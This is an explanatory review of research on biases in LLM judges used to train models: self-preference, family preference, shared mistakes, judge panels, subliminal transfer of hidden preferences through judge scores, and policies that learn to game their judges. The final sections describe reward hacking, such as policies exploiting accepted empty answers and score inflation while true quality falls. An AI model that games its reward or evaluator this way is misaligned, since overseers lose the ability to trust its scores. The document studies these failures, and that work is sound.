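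Much of the disagreement between people and GPT-4 was about style. When asked to "list the blue items", GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. Four of the six judges favoured familiar text more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally, which suggests that they respond to familiar wording, whoever wrote it. Familiarity could also explain family preference, because text from related models is usually more predictable to a judge than other text.

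However, the test left out GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured familiar text but slightly undervalued its own answers, even though they were more familiar to it than other models' answers.

Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference when they compared only the most familiar quarter of outputs. For these outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench but only 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiarity probably explains some of the preference, but not all of it. The 61% drop in the family coefficient found by Awuni and colleagues also suggests this.

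If judges favour related models because their wording is familiar, an unrelated model could rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge sees them. But the rewriting model might correct a mistake or drop a detail, and the developer would then apply the verdict to an original answer that differs in content from the version the judge read. Rewriting would also hide differences in clarity that the policy should learn from.

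A safer step is to remove only the formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold text. The style score, which is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, was 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

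Because the content stayed the same, this is good evidence that layout affects verdicts. It is weaker evidence about family preference, since judges from several families favoured the same layouts. Soumik recommends putting answers into a common format before judging but did not test whether this makes verdicts more accurate.

### Recognising its own text

A judge might also favour text because it recognises the text as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Without seeing any names, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

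The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy. As recognition improved, self-preference rose roughly in proportion, including on a second set of articles the models had not trained on.

Panickssery and colleagues tested two other explanations. They fine-tuned more copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of two summaries, and found the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. They also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified the stronger preference. Judges preferred the new summaries to the old ones only 46% of the time on average.

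The researchers acknowledge that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. The models had to choose between two summaries both when asked which was their own and when asked which was better, so the fine-tuning may simply have taught them to choose their own summary whatever the question. Training on unrelated tasks would not reveal this.

Hiding the authors' names from the judge is a sensible and easy precaution, but it may do little to reduce the bias. In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name, although another author had written it. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

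Self-preference often persists when names are hidden, as it did in the medical study. The judge may recognise its own text from the wording, or it may favour familiar text or share the author's mistakes without recognising the text, so hiding names does not show whether recognition is the cause. Swapping labels is more informative because it changes the stated author without changing the text.

Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they identified as theirs, and 0.72 for their own outputs that they did not. This fits the recognition theory, but judges could instead be identifying outputs as their own because they rate them highly.

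Recognition is a less convincing explanation for family preference. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from GPT-3.5's at least as easily as from Llama 2's. If it had mistaken GPT-3.5's text for its own, GPT-3.5's summaries should have been harder to distinguish.

### Shared mistakes

A judge may also pass a related model's wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. They called it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

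$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions by both answering correctly.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their results are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. The expected agreement is therefore

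$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{3} \approx 0.653$$

If the models actually agree on 83 questions, CAPA is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.51. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

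The inner sum runs over the options *o* for a question *x*, and the outer sum over all *N* questions. By this measure, two models that both give an option slightly more probability than the others are less alike than two that both give it a probability of 1.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. They calculated similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers, then had nine judges mark the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for every judge.

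In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B and from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from its own family. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge overrated both models, but it overrated the Qwen model more, which reversed their order.

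This is also a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. But shared mistakes would explain why objective criteria do not remove family preference, because a judge can misread a problem in the same way as its relative even when the requirement is clear.

A judge that makes different mistakes from the policy would reduce this favouritism, but choosing one from another family does not guarantee that its mistakes will differ. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Before choosing a judge, a developer could measure how closely its mistakes match the policy's on questions with known answers.

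### Panels of judges from different families

If each model family has its own biases, combining verdicts from several families should reduce the effect of those biases. For example, if one judge in a panel of three gives an answer from a related model 6 extra points and the other two are neutral, the average rises by only 2 points. Averaging does not reduce mistakes that all three judges make.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels of judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel combined three relatively small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions for which the judges had reference answers, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4.

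The comparison overstates the benefit of using a panel, because Haiku alone scored 0.749. GPT-4 also did badly partly because of its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its agreement rose to 0.725.

The evidence on bias is more encouraging. On a set of harder questions, the researchers compared each model's accuracy as scored by each judge with its accuracy as scored by people. The panel's errors varied least across models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. A panel can therefore judge models more evenly even if it is not much more accurate than its best member.

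Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined how much extra information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli calculated the effective number of independent votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

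where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With no correlation, nine judges would count as nine votes, and with perfect correlation they would count as one. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

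The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But picking that member in advance would require gold labels, so a panel may still be safer for a developer who has none.

Using judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. The error correlation was about 0.44 for each of the two same-family pairs and averaged 0.389 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

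Family made a larger difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops. The average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Some of the configurations may differ only in their prompts, which would raise the correlation within families. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one was more accurate than every individual judge. The benefit of adding a new family evidently depends on the task and on the judges already in the panel.

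The sentences in Kohli's study were not written by competing models, so the study measures general mistakes rather than favouritism. A panel of judges can reduce favouritism even if its members share many other errors, and Pombal and colleagues found some evidence of this. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's self-preference ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 when it was one of five judges in a majority vote, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

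Models that judge image captions show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write and score captions for 4,500 images. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all 12 models favoured their own captions. Models in some families also favoured each other's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured those by other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest this is because these models reuse components and training data. Using a weighted combination of judges reduced the bias and kept agreement with people about the same.

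A stricter remedy is to exclude every judge from the same company as the model under test. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tried this in *CoEval* with a system that ranks models for a particular task. The rankings did not change, and no model's score moved by more than 0.016.

The test was unlikely to reveal a problem. The rankings covered only three models, and in the ranking with known correct answers they scored 0.963, 0.921 and 0.843, so a shift of 0.016 could not easily have changed the order. The three judges in that ranking also agreed on every answer, so removing one made no difference. The result shows that excluding related judges can be harmless, but it leaves open whether including them is harmless too.

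### Changing how the judge works

Soumik compared a plain judging prompt, used as the baseline, with eight alternatives: reversing the order of the answers, adding a rubric, asking for written reasoning, taking a majority vote over three attempts by one model, using a panel of models from several families, supplying a reference answer, and two combinations of methods. The cheaper combination used a rubric, written reasoning and both answer orders.

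The main comparison covers the baseline and four of these methods on two benchmarks. MT-Bench contains ordinary questions with human preferences. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other has some superficial appeal. These are the average rates of agreement with the gold labels across the five judges:

| Method | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Both answer orders | 65.6% | 69.4% |
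| Rubric | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Written reasoning | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Cheaper combination | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The combination scored highest on MT-Bench but lower than the plain prompt on LLMBar. Soumik recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict, and a tie always counts as wrong on LLMBar. This penalty matters less for training data, because a developer can discard tied pairs. Written reasoning was the only method that raised the average on both benchmarks. It also reduced the preference for Markdown, for example from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4.

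Individual judges' results varied widely around the averages. On MT-Bench, the combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Both gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o gained less than one point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost half a point. A developer would therefore have to test a method on the judge they plan to use.

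A judge can agree better with people without showing less favouritism. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from its default to high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%. Its measured self-preference ratio went from 0.98 to 1.63, so its self-preference did not fall and may have risen.

### Evidence from training

None of the tests of hidden names, exclusion of related judges, Soumik's methods or the panels described above trained a model on the resulting verdicts. At least one panel of judges from three families has failed under training, where the policy can learn to produce answers that its judges favour. Another remedy, having the judge answer the question before it reads the policy's answer, is aimed at that problem.

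The evidence for using more specific criteria is stronger. In *RLAIF-V*, training on verdicts about single claims removed far more invented objects than training on overall scores. But the experiment did not measure family preference, so the improvement may have come from more accurate verdicts.

Goel and colleagues provide the only training result that bears directly on similarity. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled data for student models with 7 to 9 billion, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' own 79.2%. Students improved more when their original mistakes differed from those of the model that labelled their data. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

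This suggests that a policy may learn more from a model with different weaknesses. However, the small models were teaching larger ones, whereas a same-family judge is usually larger than the policy. The small models also supplied answers for the larger ones to learn, while a judge rates answers the policy has written.

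## Which part of a judge's bias reaches the trained model

DPO and GRPO both learn from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a judge's bias affects training only if it favours some of those answers over others. When one policy wrote all the answers, an equal bonus for every answer has no effect, but a preference for certain wording does, because the policy words each answer differently.

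### A simple model of the score

Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the sum of four parts:

$$s = q + b + w\,\ell + \varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the answer's quality, *b* is a constant bonus for answers by the judge's family, *ℓ* is familiarity (the mean log-probability per token under the judge), *w* is the weight the judge gives to familiarity, and *ε* is random noise. This simple model is meant for working out how each part of the score affects training, and it does not describe how a language model arrives at a score.

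For two answers from the same policy, the difference is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + w(\ell_1 - \ell_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

The bonus *b* cancels when two answers are compared, because the judge adds it to both scores. Suppose the first answer has a quality of 7.0 and a familiarity of −1.2, the second has a quality of 6.6 and a familiarity of −0.6, and *b* is 0.5. Without noise, a judge that gives familiarity a weight of *w* = 0.5 scores them 6.9 and 6.8, which is the right order. A judge with *w* = 1 scores them 6.3 and 6.5, so DPO would train the policy to prefer the worse answer. The order changes once *w* exceeds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, whatever the value of *b*.

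The same thing happens in GRPO. This table shows four attempts at one prompt, with *w* = 1:

| Attempt | Quality | Familiarity | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −1.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −1.0 |

The bonus does not change the last column. It also leaves the spread of the scores unchanged, so dividing by the spread does not reintroduce its effect. But familiarity makes the rewards for the first two attempts equal, although the first attempt is a full point better.

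Dividing by the spread of the scores can magnify the effect of familiarity. If all the attempts in a group are equally good, their scores differ only because of familiarity and noise, and the division turns these small differences into full-sized updates. The noise averages out over many groups, but familiarity keeps pushing the policy towards text to which the judge assigns high probability.

A judge may recognise its family's style more easily in some answers than in others, and so give them different bonuses. A maximum score can also make a constant bonus unequal. If the maximum is 10, a bonus of 0.5 raises one answer from 9.2 to 9.7 but another only from 9.8 to 10, which halves the gap between them. Mistakes that the judge and the trained model share also do not cancel out when answers are compared, because they raise the scores of only the answers that contain them.

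The results of Awuni and colleagues suggest that both parts exist. Familiarity accounted for much of their family coefficient, but not all of it. In the simple model, the unexplained remainder is the closest thing to a constant bonus, and the part due to familiarity could survive in training. But their judges compared answers from different families. Two attempts by one policy probably differ less in familiarity, so the effect may not be the same size in training.

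### Where the bonus does not cancel

The bonus remains when only one answer in a preference pair comes from the judge's family. With *w* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and the average familiarity gap of 0.69 from Awuni and colleagues' study, that answer would get a 1.19-point advantage. If the policy wrote it, DPO could teach the policy to keep giving its own weaker answers instead of learning from a better model. If the policy and a larger model from the same family wrote one answer each, both answers would get the bonus and it would cancel again.

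Training a reward model on pairs that mix the family's answers with other models' answers could make the judge's bonus for its own family a more lasting problem. The reward model's input doesn't include who wrote an answer, so it can reproduce the bonus only by rewarding wording typical of the family. The policy's attempts contain different amounts of that wording, so the reward model would favor some attempts over others, even if the judge gave them all the same bonus.

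The bonus also affects training when scores must meet a fixed threshold. Under LLM-jp-4's rules for helpfulness, a one-point bonus would let an answer that deserved a 6 pass the minimum score, but it would not affect whether the best and worst answers' scores were far enough apart. The bonus would therefore add weak answers to the training data without changing which answer in a pair won.

Comparisons with a rival model have the same problem. Suppose the policy earns a reward only when the judge prefers its attempt to a rival's answer with a quality of 6.5, and three attempts have qualities of 5.8, 6.2 and 7.0. On quality alone, only the third should earn a reward. But if the judge adds 0.5 to the policy's attempts for familiarity, the second scores 6.7 and earns a reward too.

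The bonus can also distort the final evaluation. The average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. The median gap was 1.09 points. This compares only the sizes of the numbers, but it suggests a developer could mistake a judge's family preference for a lead over a competitor.

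### Familiarity in reward models

Familiarity could influence reward models even when people supplied the ratings, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared 10 leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. It traced the differences to the probabilities the underlying language models gave to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled for the data.

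*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of style more directly. It took 4,800 answers by a mix of 24 language models, calculated how much more probable each answer was under one model than under others, and compared this with the scores from five reward models. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it was between 0.2 and 0.4. Some reward models gave higher scores to a particular model's style, and others gave it lower scores.

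These correlations are weak evidence about *w*, because better models may also have distinctive styles. Fein and colleagues warn that a policy could receive inflated rewards for a familiar style, but they did not train a policy to test this. They also mention earlier work in which RLHF went better when the reward model and the policy shared a base model. The improvement could come from a real advantage, such as more accurate scores, or partly from a shared style.

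### Subliminal learning

A preference can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this with text in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned an animal.

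The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions in the prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when given none.

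In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) put the hidden preference in the labels instead of the text. A neutral policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and another copy of the same model served as the judge. The researchers calculated how much the judge's probability for each list increased when its instructions said that it loved a certain animal. They marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

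The effect was measured by training a second policy with the labels reversed. The normally trained policy favoured the judge's animal more strongly than the reversed one on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no difference. So the labels alone could transmit a preference, but not for every animal.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied a similar selection rule to existing preference data. It kept the pairs in which a hidden instruction most increased a teacher's preference for the answer already marked as better. DPO on those pairs strengthened the intended trait, and the effect carried over to different student models. When someone selects data for a particular trait, the teacher and student therefore do not always need to be related for the trait to transfer.

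Both selection rules isolate the hidden preference by comparing the judge with and without its special instructions. An ordinary judge gives only one score, which mixes a hidden preference with everything else that affects it.

### A hidden preference in the judge's full score

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's hidden preference can survive in that full score. They used GRPO to train two policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on lists the policies wrote of either invented words or numbers such as 4.27. The judge was the policy's starting model, given a favourite animal through instructions or fine-tuning. Rules excluded the names of the animals in the experiment from the lists. The judge scored the lists in groups of eight, and each score was the log-probability it assigned to the list, so the policy never saw any text written by the judge.

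GRPO changes a policy's animal preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that preferred different animals. Before and after 80 training steps, they measured the margin *B*, the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 test items. For a judge that likes sloths and one that likes lemurs, the transfer is

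$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur}}\right)$$

In one experiment with Llama and numbers, the margin between sloth and lemur changed by −0.595 under the sloth judge and by −0.772 under the lemur judge. Both policies moved towards lemurs, but the one trained with the sloth judge moved less, which gives a transfer of +0.089 in the judges' direction. Someone who looked only at the sloth judge's run would conclude that the judge had failed.

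The experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two cells because the untrained policy broke the rules for its lists too often. The other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs each. Kim and Choi established transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in 20 reported effects would be false on average. One more cell narrowly missed that standard but passed a looser one. All 18 effects were in the direction the judges preferred, and six came from lists of numbers.

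In one of the 18 cells, up to 18% of the early lists contained words that suggested the animal, a slug, such as "squishy" and "gooey". The other 17 results remained established when the researchers excluded that cell. They detected no effect in the remaining 28 cells, which does not prove there was none.

The judges' preferences showed up in small features of the lists. In lists of invented words, judges favoured letters from their animal's name. In lists of numbers, naming an animal in the judge's instructions shifted the judge's preference towards larger or smaller numbers, regardless of the animal's real size. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left much of this shift in place, so part of the bias came from the animal's name being in the instructions, whether the judge was told to love or hate the animal.

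The removal test split each judge's score into a shared part and a part due to its favourite animal. If *c* is the average of the two judges' scores for a list and *d* is half the difference between them, the reward is

$$r = c + \alpha d$$

With *α* = 1, this is the judge's normal score. With *α* = 0, both policies receive the same reward. Kim and Choi tried this in two cells:

| | Transfer with the normal reward | Transfer without the difference |
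|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | +0.073 | −0.034 |
| Llama, numbers | +0.089 | +0.004 |

The policies changed about as much overall as before, so a failure of training does not explain why the transfer disappeared. A result like this was expected, since two policies with identical rewards should not differ on average, but the test confirms that the difference between the judges caused the transfer. Doubling the difference between the judges increased the transfer in the first cell and reduced it in the second, but neither change was statistically significant.

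The effect is small. Transfer averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, so the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed between the paired policies by a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.035}$, or about 1.07. If one policy were equally likely to choose either name, the other would choose its judge's favourite about 51.7% of the time.

The policies' sampled answers usually did not change. Kim and Choi checked 12 cells and found shifts towards the judge's animal in two of them, of 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

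### Larger judges and judges from another family

In the main experiment, the judge and the policy shared a checkpoint. Kim and Choi then replaced the judge with Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, so that each policy had a larger judge from its own family and one from the other. They also tried the other family's small model. These were the results:

| Judge | Cells trained | Cells with established transfer | Average transfer | Average with the policy's own model as judge |
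|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, other family | 46 | 0 | +0.002 | +0.016 |
| 8B model, same family | 8 | 0 | −0.007 | +0.041 |
| 8B model, other family | 8 | 0 | +0.012 | +0.041 |

The larger same-family judge's scores reflected its favourite animal about as strongly as scores from the policy's own model did. The policy changed during training, but Kim and Choi did not detect any transfer of the animal preference.

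A simplified version of their analysis shows how this can happen. The expected change in the policy's margin after one step is roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

where *η* is the learning rate, $A_i$ is list *i*'s score relative to its group, and $k_i$ measures how much making that list more probable would also shift the policy's animal preference. Suppose that four lists have *k* values of 2, 2, 1 and 1. A judge that gives them +1, +1, −1 and −1 produces a sum of 2. A judge that gives them +1, −1, +1 and −1 has an equally strong preference, but the sum is zero.

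The larger judges behaved more like the second judge in this example. The part of their scores due to the favourite animal correlated at most 0.12 with the same part of the own-model judge's scores. The correlation between an 8B model's *k* values and the policy's was only slightly higher within a family, averaging 0.12 compared with 0.08 across families.

This is evidence that sharing a checkpoint matters much more than sharing a family, at least for hidden preferences. It does not rule out a small effect from a larger model in the same family, since the test covered only eight cells with eight pairs of runs each. Kim and Choi also chose cells where the own-model judge had already succeeded, which probably inflates that judge's average of +0.041 and exaggerates the drop.

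A larger judge's visible preferences may still reach the policy despite this result. A preference for bullet points or a confident tone concerns features that the policy can produce directly, so its transfer does not depend on a coincidental link between meaningless lists and animal names.

### From animals to rude and harsh answers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with pairs of judges. One judge's instructions expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other's expressed a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies again wrote only invented words or numbers, and the judge was always the policy's own starting model. There were 12 cells with 40 pairs of runs each.

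At the end of training, transfer was established in six cells, five of which involved Qwen. The policy had moved towards the judge's trait in four of the six cells and away from it in the other two. The largest effect came from pairing a judge biased towards harshness with a Qwen policy that wrote invented words.

The researchers could partly predict these results before training by measuring whether the lists the judge favoured would also move the policy towards the trait. The three cells with the weakest match showed no transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. Two of those nine reversed during training and ended up moving away from the judge's trait.

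Kim and Choi describe these traits as reaching the policy's answers, but they tested this by asking the policy to describe itself, with questions such as "What is your style when you reply?" They did not measure whether it became ruder or harsher to users. The policy's choices between two descriptions shifted by an estimated one percentage point at most. Kim and Choi also did not try a larger judge with these traits.

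### Log-probabilities and written verdicts

Kim and Choi's judge never gave a verdict on quality. It only supplied the probability that it would have written the same list, so in the simple model its score contains familiarity and nothing else. If *π* is the policy's distribution over texts and $p_J$ is the judge's, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p_J] = -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_J) - H(\pi)$$

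leaving aside the rules about which lists are valid. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution is from the judge's, and the entropy *H* measures how varied the policy's output is. The reward therefore pulls the policy towards texts that the judge finds probable, and towards repeating the most probable ones.

A log-probability summed over a whole text also favours short texts, because every extra token lowers the total. In one cell, the policy's lists shrank to about 30 characters by the end of training. When Kim and Choi used the average per token instead, the lists stayed at about 79 characters. The transfer fell from 0.089 to 0.033 but did not disappear, so something other than length also carried the preference.

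When a judge writes a choice or a score, a hidden preference reaches the policy only if it affects that decision. If the reward is instead the log-probability the judge assigns to the answer, it adds up the preference's small effects on every token. Log-probabilities also give nearly every attempt a different reward, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if the judge writes "7" for all of them. Using the judge's expected score makes such ties less likely.

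Magistrali and colleagues made a preliminary comparison. They had a judge read two lists of numbers and choose one, in both orders, and trained the policy on the results with DPO. As before, the table shows how often the normally trained policy favoured the judge's animal more strongly than the policy with reversed labels:

| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
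| Written choice, preference from instructions | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Written choice, preference from fine-tuning and instructions | 2% | 84% | 62% |

Magistrali and colleagues describe the transfer through written choices as weaker, but the 0% result for cats means the policy consistently moved in the wrong direction, since no difference would give about 50%. Only the fine-tuned judge produced the expected result for lions and pandas.

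Even these written choices were unusual, because the judge had been instructed to follow its "inner preferences". Normal instructions are to pick the better answer, which may leave less room for a hidden preference. Neither this study nor Kim and Choi's study tested written verdicts from a larger judge of the same family, the kind that RLAIF projects would normally use.

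## When the trained model learns to please the judge

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for training, because training changes the answers it has to score. Whenever the judge overrates an answer, the policy becomes more likely to write others like it, so an error that was rare in the test can become common. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen even if the judge doesn't favor answers from its own model family.

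### Why a fixed test can mislead

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of most wrong ones, but 60% of wrong answers of one unusual kind. If only one test answer in 1,000 is of that kind, the flaw lowers the judge's measured accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the policy solves 20% of its training prompts, an ordinary attempt earns a reward 23% of the time, compared with 60% for an answer of the unusual kind. Training will therefore favour the unusual kind as soon as the policy starts to produce it.

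In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's flaws a policy finds first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using judges that compared each answer with a reference answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. A flaw's exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of answers per training step. If 2% of the 256 answers in a step are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of them, the policy receives about three undeserved rewards per step.

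In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was also the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. A judge's test accuracy poorly predicted its safety. One judge with a test accuracy of 97.9% failed in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, whose accuracy was 93.3%, failed in one of three.

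Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the way GRPO normalizes rewards helps explain why. If the judge accepts one attempt out of eight, that attempt's reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If it accepts six, the reward for each accepted attempt is only about 0.5 standard deviations above. An undeserved reward therefore has a much larger effect when the policy's other attempts fail.

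Lyu and colleagues had to add the empty answers to the policy's fine-tuning data because the original model almost never produced them. Without this step, the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 training steps. The experiment shows which flaws a policy finds first, but not how often ordinary training leads to exploitation. In two additional runs, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the policy's family. The policy learned to exploit it both times, even though the judge had access to the correct answer.

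A test can also mislead when developers have tuned the judge on the test's own examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that reached 80% agreement with human labels on the small set used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set. In the same project, a program that automatically rewrote another model's instructions identified keywords the judge favoured and made the model include them in every explanation.

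### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges' test results with the results of training policies on those judges' scores. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. They then used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. Throughout training, both the judge and the reference scored the policy's answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

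When the judges scored without reasoning first, their scores rose until most policies received the maximum of 9. The reference's scores rose at first and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, although with larger ones the fall came later and from a higher peak. The researchers tried four strengths of the usual RLHF safeguard, a penalty on the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point, but none prevented the hacking.

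The Qwen3-4B and Llama policies both learned to exploit the Qwen3-14B judge, although only the Qwen policy is from the judge's family. The study can't show whether sharing a family made the problem better or worse. All the judges had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's scores, which may have removed much of any preference for their own family.

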